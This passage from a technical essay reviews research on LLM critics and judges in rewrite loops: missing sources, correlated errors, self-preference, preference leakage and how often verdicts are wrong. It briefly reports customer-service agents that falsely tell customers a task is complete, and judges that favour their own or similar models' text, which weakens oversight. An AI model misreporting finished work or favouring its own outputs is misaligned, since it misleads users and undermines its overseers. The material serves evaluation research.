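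A missing source causes false alarms as well as misses. On FRANK, a set of news summaries with labelled errors, the judge without the article flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the correct ones.

The number of extra errors the source reveals is less certain. On RAGTruth, showing the judge the source raised the share of marked errors it found from 65% to 91% when a small model decided whether each complaint matched a marked error. Under a stricter rule based on quoted text, the share fell from 95% to 92%, because the judge without the source quoted so much of each answer that its quotes included most of the errors anyway. The LLM-AggreFact scores don't depend on matching complaints to marked errors.

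### What happens when a rewriter acts on the critique

In a loop, a critic that isn't shown the source can also damage the text, because the rewriter acts on its complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, a benchmark of requests with constraints that a program can check, such as length, format or required keywords. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B together wrote 1,080 responses, which initially met about 84% of their 1,664 constraints. Gemini 2.5 Flash critiqued the responses, each generator rewrote its own, and the benchmark's program scored the results.

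The uninformed critic received only the response, while the informed critic also received the instruction. In a control, the rewriter received an order to revise but no critique, though it could still check its own work against the instruction. In a fourth version, it received the program's exact list of failed constraints. The keep and fix rates below are estimates from the paper's counts and apply to single constraints, not whole drafts.

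| What the rewriter received | Constraints broken | Keep rate | Fix rate | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique from the uninformed critic | 331 | 76% | 34% | −14.5 |
| Only an order to revise | 56 | 96% | 37% | +2.5 |
| Critique from the informed critic | 64 | 95% | 49% | +3.8 |
| Exact list of failures | 13 | 99% | 42% | +5.9 |

With the uninformed critique, the rewriter made almost as many repairs as in the control (90 compared with 98) but broke about six times as many constraints. The critic had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints. The rewriter broke the other 146, which the critic had not mentioned, while editing something else.

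By the break-even formula, a loop with these rates would help only a generator that met fewer than about 59% of its constraints. On a subset of 300 responses, the pass rate under the uninformed critic fell toward that level over three rounds, from 0.851 to 0.731, 0.706 and then 0.683. Under the informed critic it rose to about 0.926, compared with 0.899 for repeated orders to revise and 0.931 for the exact list.

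After one round, however, the informed critic was only 1.3 points ahead of the control on the full set and about a point behind on the subset. This is probably because it flagged about half of the constraints that the responses already satisfied, even though it was given the instruction. Asking it directly whether the response met every constraint reduced these false alarms from 55% to 41% but did not improve the result. The form of the critic's report also mattered. When the critic sent only a score from 1 to 5, the rewriter gained 3.6 points, compared with 5.9 on the same subset with no critique.

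When Kumar and colleagues had the rewriter act only on the uninformed critic's most serious complaint, the loss shrank from 10.1 points to 3.8. Showing the critic a random 63% of the constraints turned a loss of 12.0 points into a gain of 4.2, nearly as large as the gain from showing all of them.

### A missing system prompt or source

The uninformed critic on IFEval had less information than most deployed critics because it never received the task. A deployed critic usually receives the user's request but may lack the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the company's policy or the retrieved source.

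To imitate a missing system prompt, the researchers had a model remove every requirement on format, length, case, keywords and structure from each request, and gave the critic what was left. The loop fixed 28 constraints but broke 66, and the pass rate fell by 8.0 points. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same loss. To imitate a missing source, they showed the critic questions and answers from HaluEval QA without the supporting text. On GSM8K, the critic saw the worked solution without the problem. They repeated most of the tests with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the critic. The table shows the change after one round, in percentage points, on 300 items per dataset.

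| What the critic lacked | Gemini without it | Gemini with it | Haiku without it | Haiku with it | Only told to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction (IFEval) | −12.0 | +4.8 | −9.2 | +7.1 | +5.9 |
| Constraints only (IFEval) | −8.0 | +4.8 | not tested | +7.1 | +5.9 |
| Supporting text (HaluEval QA) | −3.7 | +1.3 | −7.3 | +15.7 | −3.0 |
| The problem (GSM8K) | −3.7 | −2.0 | −3.7 | +5.7 | −19.3 |

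The third row is closest to the shop's case. With Gemini, the loss was about the same as from an instruction to revise, so the critique itself may have done no extra harm. With Haiku, the loss was larger, at 6.3 and 6.7 points in two repeat runs. The benefit of the supporting text varied even more, from almost nothing with Gemini to 15.7 points with Haiku. A critic needs the source to find this kind of error, but not every model uses it well.

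A bad critique is worse than none except on GSM8K, where being told to revise broke 69 of 265 correct solutions. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a rewriter can reread an instruction and check its response against it, but has nothing new to check a finished calculation against, so pressure to revise leads it to change correct answers.

The IFEval results are the strongest part of this evidence, because a program scored them and the team had predicted the harm. Many of the paper's other predictions failed. The team had committed 83 testable clauses to a private repository, which outsiders could not check. Of the 81 it tested, 32 met their threshold and 50 went in the predicted direction. The later runs, with hidden constraints and with Haiku, had no committed predictions. The rewriters were also small models, which may follow a wrong critique more readily than large ones would.

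### Policies and records of actions

None of these loops withheld a company policy from the critic, but *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 LLM judges with and without a written safety policy. The judges decided whether users' requests were safe. On average, they were about equally accurate either way, probably because the policy resembled the rules they had learned in training.

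The team then changed the policy. One version made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe, and another made even neutral information on sensitive subjects unsafe. Under the new policies, over 15% of the verdicts on a multilingual set of requests should have changed, but the judges changed about 5%. When the team replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts, so they could evidently apply much more of the new policy than they had with the original labels. A company with an unusual rule therefore has to test its critic on cases where that rule differs from common practice, because a critic that ignores the policy would still score well on an ordinary test set.

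A critic that sees a whole conversation can still fail to check it properly. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that tell the customer a task is complete when the database shows otherwise. Five judge models read whole transcripts under five different prompts and, in one condition, with the true task specification. They were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no combination exceeded 0.65. Confident wording at the end of a transcript made the judges more inclined to believe the task was complete, whether or not it was.

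Mohammadi's contrasting result, perfect detection of faulty steps, came from inserting clear-cut faults into a scripted process and telling the judge to check each step. When the same judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and correct runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69. When told to check the steps, it often missed faults in the reply. Of four invented promises that the program added to replies, it flagged one every time and the other three once in 42 cases. The shop's critic would need both the passages and an instruction to compare each statement in the draft with them.

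### How much of the source, and in what form

Long sources make each critique slower and more expensive, and the critic may not need all of the text. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the critic only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. It found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when given the whole source. False alarms rose slightly, from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When they numbered the sentences of the full source and required a citation for each complaint, false alarms fell to 2.88 and the critic found 92.2% of the errors. These figures come from a single run with one critic model and depend on the more lenient way of matching complaints to errors.

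Selecting text by its closeness to a claim could go wrong in the shop. The draft's "30 days for a full refund" is closest in wording to the passage on unopened items, which appears to confirm it. Selecting three sentences would probably also include the rule for opened headphones, but selecting only one might not.

Showing the judge the wrong source is worse than showing it none. With passages for a different question, the judge raised 20.9 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 12.4 with no passages and 7.5 with the right ones. Adding ten unrelated documents to the right passages did much less damage, lowering recall from 92.3% to 87.3%. Having the judge restate the source before judging did not help with long documents, where balanced accuracy fell from 70.0% to 66.5%.

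### Reference answers

Some teams already have an approved answer to a question and could show it to the critic, either instead of the source or alongside it. Kumar and colleagues tested both options on two kinds of task. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| What the judge received | News summaries (FRANK) | Questions with one answer (HaluEval QA) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 56.5 | 64.5 |
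| Reference only | 55.2 | 91.9 |
| Source only | 76.9 | 85.2 |
| Both | 61.8 | 90.3 |

A reference summary is only one of many good summaries of an article, so a judge that compares a draft with it may flag true sentences that the reference omits. When the judge saw the reference as well as the article, it wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. It seemed to have mostly stopped using the article. A reference is more helpful when a question has only one right answer, because a mismatch is then usually an error. Part of that advantage is mechanical, since a correct answer repeats the reference. Repeat runs gave nearly the same results, but the comparison covers only one judge and one dataset for each kind of task.

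*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that references helped on open-ended tasks too. Eleven judges chose the better of two responses, and a reference written by GPT-4o raised their average agreement with people from 72.3% to 79.1%. The gain depended on the prompt explaining how to use the reference. With an earlier prompt that included a reference without this explanation, agreement reached 74.0%. The difference from the FRANK result may come from the task. In a comparison, content missing from the reference can count against both responses, while a critic listing faults in a single draft reports each instance as a fault. But the paper also reports gains when judges scored single responses, so the difference in task can't fully explain the results.

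References can also be wrong. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), giving GPT-5.2 the official solution reduced its average marking error from 0.131 to 0.083 of the available marks, while a false solution raised it to 0.381. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports the opposite failure. Judges given wrong reference answers in place of correct ones tended to ignore a reference that contradicted what they had learned in training, and common prompt changes did not fix this. A judge probably relies more on its training for a well-known fact than for a worked physics solution, so a team cannot assume its critic will always follow an approved answer.

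Incomplete references are harder to notice. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) examined 26 factually correct answers that had been labeled wrong based on reference answers. Judges given only the references scored them 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1 on average, while judges given retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. The team proposed a grader that accepts any answer matching the reference and checks the rest against evidence retrieved using only the question. On new answers, its average error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders. A critic could likewise accept a draft that matches an approved answer without treating a mismatch as proof of an error.

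### Records with gaps

A critic may also receive a record of which documents are still valid. Three independent researchers tested judges given such a record on internet technical standards, where newer documents replace older ones (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026, *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*). Each judge saw an answer that cited a replaced standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new documents. With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of 48 such errors. The researchers then deleted 24 of the replacements from the record, so that it listed those old standards as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 errors each judge caught.

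| Judge | Documents, no record | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The judges made no comment on most of the errors they missed. Replacing "in force" with the accurate "no replacement recorded" did not help them catch the errors they had stopped catching. A warning that the record was incomplete led three judges to catch most of those errors again, but it also brought back false alarms. Of 48 answers citing older standards that were still valid, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 and Gemini 6, up from none for each.

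Every judge caught fewer errors after the deletions, and a second random set of deletions gave the same pattern, but with only 24 errors per judge, the differences between models are uncertain. If the shop leaves the label "current" on an outdated help page, the critic may trust that label over a newer page in the same prompt.

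## Errors that the critic and the generator share

A critic that is given the passage on opened headphones can still approve the draft's figure of 30 days. If the generator misread the passage, a critic built on the same model may misread it the same way and conclude that the draft agrees with its source.

A critic and a generator are likely to share errors for several reasons. When they are the same model with different prompts, they have the same weights and therefore the same gaps in knowledge. Models from different companies have often been trained on much of the same public text. Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, which passes on style and possibly mistakes. A critic that continues the generator's conversation also has the reasoning behind an error in its context before it judges the result.

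Three different effects can make a model seem to favour its own work. When errors are correlated, the critic misses a fault because it would have made the same mistake itself, whoever wrote the text. Self-preference is a tendency to rate familiar text too highly, which can occur even when the text contains no error. A model can also fail to question text presented as its own, although it would correct the same text from a user. Presenting the draft as someone else's work may fix this last failure, but not correlated errors.

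### The chance that two checkers miss the same fault

Suppose two critics check the same drafts and each misses 30% of the faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In general, with miss rates m1 and m2:

share missed by both = m1·m2 + φ·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

φ (phi) is the correlation between the two critics' misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the critics miss exactly the same faults. The formula is the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no outcomes, rearranged. With both miss rates at 0.3, the square root is 0.21. If φ is 0.5, the share of faults missed by both critics is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%, more than double the 9% expected if the misses were independent.

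A team can measure φ by running both critics on drafts with known faults. Suppose each critic misses 60 of 200 faulty drafts. If their misses were independent, about 18 drafts would get past both. If 39 do, φ is 0.5.

A general test set can overstate how well a critic catches its own generator's faults. In the same example, the second critic misses 30% of all faults but 65% of the faults the first one missed (0.195 / 0.3). A generator is like the first critic, because every fault in its draft is one that it let through. A critic that catches 70% of the faults in a general test set might therefore catch only 35% of the faults its own generator makes.

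Each additional check of the same kind helps less than the one before. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models a system that releases an answer only if every check accepts it. Each fault has its own chance of passing a check, so the faults that survive the early checks are mostly the ones that nearly always pass. Han assumes a generator that is right half the time, checks that miss 30% of faults on average and never raise false alarms, and a correlation of 0.3. After one check, 23% of the released answers are wrong. After five, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times the share that independent checks would leave.

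Some faults may get past every critic of a given kind. If one fault in ten does, about 9% of the answers released in Han's example are still wrong no matter how many checks the team adds. These results come from a mathematical model, not from deployed critics. Han concludes that builders should change the model family or the source of evidence instead of adding checks, and should measure a critic on the errors of the generator it checks.

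### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) studied more than 350 models. On the Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

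On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to models' agreement on their errors, and a shared base architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and architectures. Two Helm models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

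These percentages show how often two models' wrong answers match on questions that both got wrong, while φ measures whether the models go wrong on the same questions. Both matter to a loop. A critic that would have given the same wrong answer as the draft will probably accept it, while one that would have made a different mistake may object.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ between pairs of models, using nine models from seven families. The models classified whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to what the shop's critic does with a draft and a passage. The average φ was 0.39. With that value and miss rates of 0.3 in the joint-miss formula, about 17% of faults would get past both critics. This estimate is rough because Kohli counted every wrong judgement, including false alarms, and not only missed faults.

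Choosing models from different developers only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors. The average φ was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different developers. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli calculated that the nine votes carried as much information as 2.2 independent votes. When Kohli asked the models to reason before answering, φ rose to 0.46.

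In this test, the correct answer was defined as the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. This study and the one by Kim and colleagues used models from early 2025 or before, so they can't show whether the trend has continued in today's models.

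### Why a generator's own errors are harder to catch

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images. In a fresh context, each model then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. The analysis accounted for differences in how lenient the judges were and how plausible the wrong answers were.

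As judges, all six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher depending on the model. At those ratios, a judge that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

A further test suggests that correlated errors are a large part of the cause. When Jin and colleagues had the models answer the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, 79% of the new answers matched the old error or were compatible with it. A model that repeats an error independently could approve it even without a preference for its own wording. The models were poor at judging answers, accepting 71% of all wrong ones, so the size of the effect may be different for a strong model reading a returns policy.

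Subtler errors can also be harder to catch, even when the critic and generator are unrelated. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) used GPT-4o mini to check answers to GSM8K problems from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. The critic accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model, after which the rate levelled off. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to the larger models' more convincing mistakes. Upgrading the generator can therefore cause an unchanged critic to miss a larger share of errors.

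A stronger critic caught more wrong answers but also rejected some correct ones. On harder maths problems answered by a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers and GPT-4.1 only about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when 39% were wrong, which works out to rejecting about one in seven correct answers.

The critic's own records don't show the errors it missed. In another of the team's experiments, the error rate of the delivered answers was about 3% throughout according to GPT-4o mini's verdicts, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

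Agreement between a model's draft and its later judgement is not necessarily a good sign. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then to judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves most often also tended to reproduce more physician-confirmed medical mistakes. This is only an association across ten models, but it would arise if the critic shared the generator's misunderstandings.

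### Self-preference and preference leakage

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that LLM judges can recognise their own text and tend to prefer it. Researchers later investigated whether the preference extends to other models' text.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models to questions in a range of subjects, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it in their answers and mistakes, and the link remained after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version with known answers and the small Qwen model 41%.

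Goel and colleagues describe this as an affinity bias, but correlated errors could produce the same pattern. A judge that makes the same error as another model will mark that model's wrong answer as correct, regardless of style. Kim and colleagues found this when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The key inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the judge. It also lowered the scores of models that were more accurate than the judge, because it counted their correct answers as wrong on questions the judge had missed.

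*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating a preference for style. The researchers trained copies of a small model on 30,000 answers from different large models, and called each copy the "student" of the model that wrote its training answers. The large models then judged the students against each other. The leakage score measures by what percentage each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. For example, the score would be 24% if each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that student 38%.

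The table shows the scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaged over two benchmarks.

| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score was close to zero between students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the bias was not universal. Where it occurred, the judges identified their students no better than by guessing, so they did not seem to recognise them. Yet a small classifier could tell the students' texts apart 82% of the time, so training had left detectable traces. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their characteristic style, the score for one pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

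If a company trains a cheap generator on a large model's answers and then uses the large model as the critic, the critic may favour the style the generator learned from it, even though the two models have different names and sizes. In Li and colleagues' tests, warning the judge about this bias in its prompt did not reduce it, but adjusting the judge's scores with a separate set of labelled examples cut their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

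The damage probably depends on the critic's task. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and more on writing and other subjective tasks. A critic that compares each statement with a passage has less room for self-preference than one that grades a draft from 1 to 10.

### The same error in the model's own words and in a user's

Chat models receive conversations with markers showing whether the user or the model wrote each part. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used these markers to test whether a model treats an error differently when the error appears to be its own.

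Tsui put a wrong answer, worded identically, either in the model's own reply, which the model then continued, or in the user's message, which the model had to respond to. In the simplest case, the question was what 1 + 1 makes and the planted answer was 3. Other items contained faulty solutions to maths problems. If a model corrects the 3 in the user's message but not in its own reply, an inability to do the arithmetic can't explain the failure.

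Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open non-reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. This is the relative drop in the recovery rate when the same errors appear in a model's own replies instead of users' messages. A model with the average blind spot that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages would recover from about 28% of them in its own replies. Among commercial models, the blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

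Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Further training on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced it by 76.0%. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these figures don't measure whether adding "Wait" also leads models to change correct answers.

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In several common sets of training conversations, the typical example contains no words that introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two of the sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. This fits Silver and colleagues' finding that the reasoning model R1 usually recovered from errors planted in its own reasoning.

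A critic in a separate call already has the advantage of seeing the draft as outside text, but it may still miss most of the generator's own mistakes. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as a user's text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed some of the others because they lacked the relevant knowledge, and showing them the text as a user's would not supply it. A builder who tests a critic with planted errors could therefore greatly overestimate how many of the generator's real mistakes it will find.

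### Whether a different critic model helps

The usual remedy for shared errors is a critic from another developer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested this remedy on 30 texts that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Claude also planted five errors in each text, including false facts, contradictions and missing functions. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then reviewed the texts in 900 sessions under ten set-ups, and a program matched the errors they reported to the planted ones.

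In the main comparison, each text received two reviews, and an error counted as found if it was identified in at least one of them. One GPT-5.4 review failed, so the comparison with two GPT-5.4 reviews covers 29 texts and 145 errors.

| Pair of reviews | Errors found |
|---|---|
| Two by Claude in fresh sessions | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
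| One by Claude, one by GPT-5.4, same 29 texts | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

The mixed pair led two Claude reviews by 14 points, which was statistically significant, and two GPT-5.4 reviews by 4.1 points, which was not (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was different from Claude or because it was a better reviewer, and the study doesn't show which. Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so any pair of them included a weak run, while the GPT-5.4 run in the mixed pair found 64. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

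The mixed pair's misses were also correlated. The two reviewers had 65 misses in common among the 150 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent. The joint-miss formula gives a φ of about 0.31 for these counts.

As a single reviewer, GPT-5.4 scored slightly but not significantly higher than Claude in a fresh session. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored lower than Claude. Outside models also raised false alarms. Using a keyword count, Song attributed 9.4% of them to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, mostly complaints that a real feature or tool did not exist. The shop could have the same problem with a new product.

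Moving Claude's review from the original conversation to a fresh session also made no significant difference, although the two set-ups differed in other ways. An explicit request to find errors may already remove much of the blind spot that Tsui measured in models simply continuing their own text.

The study has serious limits. Claude planted the errors on purpose, whereas a same-model critic would be most likely to share mistakes that Claude made because it believed them. The same-model reviews survive only as transcribed files, without the model's original output. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. That run was not part of the 42.7% result, but Song describes the remaining same-model records as unverified too.

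The scoring may also have put Claude at a disadvantage. The program looked for Korean keywords, but 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The headline figures come from one of the better combinations of runs. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%. When Song applied the same comparison to an older public dataset of errors that models had actually made, the mixed pair gained only 0.5 points, not distinguishable from zero.

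In other tests, the results depended heavily on which models served as critics. In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, the outside critic caught fewer errors than the model judging its own work but raised far fewer false alarms. In a small pilot in *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026), a panel of three Claude models and a panel of models from three developers both caught 98% of the bugs planted in code, but the mixed panel wrongly flagged 47% of the clean programs, compared with 27% for the Claude panel. The mixed panel also contained weaker models, so the pilot is weak evidence about the effect of diversity itself, though it shows that a more diverse panel can raise more false alarms.

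Changing how answers are checked can help even when the model stays the same. Jin and colleagues designed a procedure for rechecking a critic's accepted answers to questions about images. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer, then writes a neutral question about the visible detail that would decide between the two answers. A fresh call examines the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and a final call decides which answer the observation supports. The share of wrong answers accepted was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only had the model judge the question independently.

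The check also rejects some correct answers. A preliminary version rejected 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers and 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. The check also needs a rival answer, and a model that repeats its mistake may not produce one. In the shop's case, an equivalent check would use a model call that receives only the passages and the question of how many days a customer has to return opened headphones. Ordinary code could then compare the call's answer with the number in the draft.

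## How reliable the critic's verdicts are

A critic can give a wrong verdict even when it has the right passages and shares few errors with the generator. It can overlook the 30 days, object to the order number, or reject a draft it accepted an hour earlier. Most measurements of these errors were made on LLM judges that score or compare finished answers.

### Agreement with people

Zheng and colleagues began this line of research in 2023 by comparing GPT-4's choices between two answers with people's choices on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. According to Yagubyan's summary in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4 matched human preferences well in aggregate, but the order and length of the two answers biased its choices. *MindTailor* (2026) cites Zheng and colleagues as finding that people agreed with each other about 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included.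 A judge that matches people 80% of the time with ties excluded therefore does about as well as another person would.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested ten newer judges on four sets of human-labelled answers in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. The table shows the best judge on each set.

| Test set | Task | Best judge | Matches with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Choose between two answers, one deceptively attractive | GLM-5.1 | 90.0% |
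| PandaLM | Choose between two answers on general topics | MiniMax-M2.7 | 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Predict which answer a user preferred | mimo-v2-pro | 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | Grade one technical answer on three levels | GLM-5.1 | 68.0% |

No judge was best on all four tasks. The last task is the most like a critic's and has the lowest figure, partly because it has three possible grades and partly because people also disagreed about them. On Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and has a maximum of 1, the best judge reached 0.620 and people reached 0.562. On PandaLM, people reached 0.920 and the best judge 0.753, so the judge still had room to improve there. Newer versions of a judge were not reliably better. Across four successive MiniMax releases, none differed from the one before it by a statistically significant amount.

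Agreement is highest when the rubric leaves little room for personal judgment. In *SciIntBench* (2026), two judges used a fixed decision rubric to label responses to requests that tested research integrity, and they agreed on 96.3% of 20,548 verdicts. Three people using the same rubric agreed on 90.5% to 93.2% of a sample. Results in healthcare are more mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that judges often showed moderate to strong agreement with experts, but agreement varied widely between tasks.

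Judges can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges scored the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning with an agreement of 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly (0.16 to 0.33) with the average of three human annotators' scores. The annotators agreed with each other at just 0.09, so no judge could have matched them closely. Still, the judges' consistency evidently came from something other than shared human standards.

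An accurate average can hide errors on individual answers. *BenGER* (2026) had a judge grade solutions to German legal problems, and its average grade was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average. But in a formal test of whether a judge could replace a reviewer, GPT-5.4-mini passed when the solutions were written by people and failed when they were written by LLMs. The number of reviewers was small, but the failure is relevant to critic-and-rewrite loops because the critic evaluates only LLM-written text.

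### Rare faults

Suppose 50 of the shop's next 1,000 drafts are faulty, and the critic flags 80% of the faulty drafts and 10% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good drafts | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All drafts | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The rewriter receives 135 drafts, of which 95 (70%) have no faults. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 19 times as many good drafts as faulty ones.

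This critic agrees with the truth on 895 drafts, or 89.5%. A critic that accepted every draft would agree on 95% and catch no bad drafts. Because 95% of the drafts are good, agreement mostly measures how a critic treats good drafts, and a team that used it to choose between these two critics would choose the one that accepts everything.

Whether the 95 unnecessary rewrites do harm depends on the rewriter. If it repairs half of the 40 faulty drafts it receives and spoils one in ten of the 95 good ones, the loop repairs 20 drafts and spoils 9.5, a net gain of 10.5 per thousand.

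### Moving the threshold

If the critic gives a score from 1 to 10, the gate can be stricter or more lenient. The flag rates below are invented for illustration, except for the middle row, which repeats the example above. The last column assumes the same rewriter.

| The gate orders a rewrite if the score is | Faulty drafts flagged (of 50) | Good drafts flagged (of 950) | Share of rewrites done on good drafts | Net gain in good drafts |
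|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9 | 45 | 190 | 81% | 3.5 |
| Below 7 | 40 | 95 | 70% | 10.5 |
| Below 5 | 25 | 19 | 43% | 10.6 |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 catches 15 more faults but sends 76 more good drafts to the rewriter, and the two effects cancel out. Raising it again to 9 catches only 5 more faults and loses most of the gain. In general, a rewrite pays off if

chance of a fault × chance of repairing it > chance of no fault × chance of spoiling a good draft

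With this rewriter, the gate should trigger a rewrite only when the chance of a fault is above one in six. A rewriter that spoiled fewer good drafts would justify a lower threshold.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a real choice between two judges at Meta. Both looked for safety violations in 1,000 answers, 83 of which were violations. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable answers, while Judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Judge B had the higher plain accuracy, at 90% to 85%, but Judge A had the higher balanced accuracy, which gives violations and acceptable answers equal weight, at 81% to 75%.

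Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for comparing how often different models misbehave, and their argument is sound for that purpose. A loop acts on each verdict, so it needs a different measure. If the rewriter repairs half of the faulty answers and spoils one in ten of the good ones, the loop would gain about 18 good answers with critic A and about 17 with critic B. If the rewriter spoils two in ten, the loop would gain 5 with A and 10 with B. A team therefore can't tell which critic is better without also testing the rewriter.

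### CriticGPT and the code reviewer that followed

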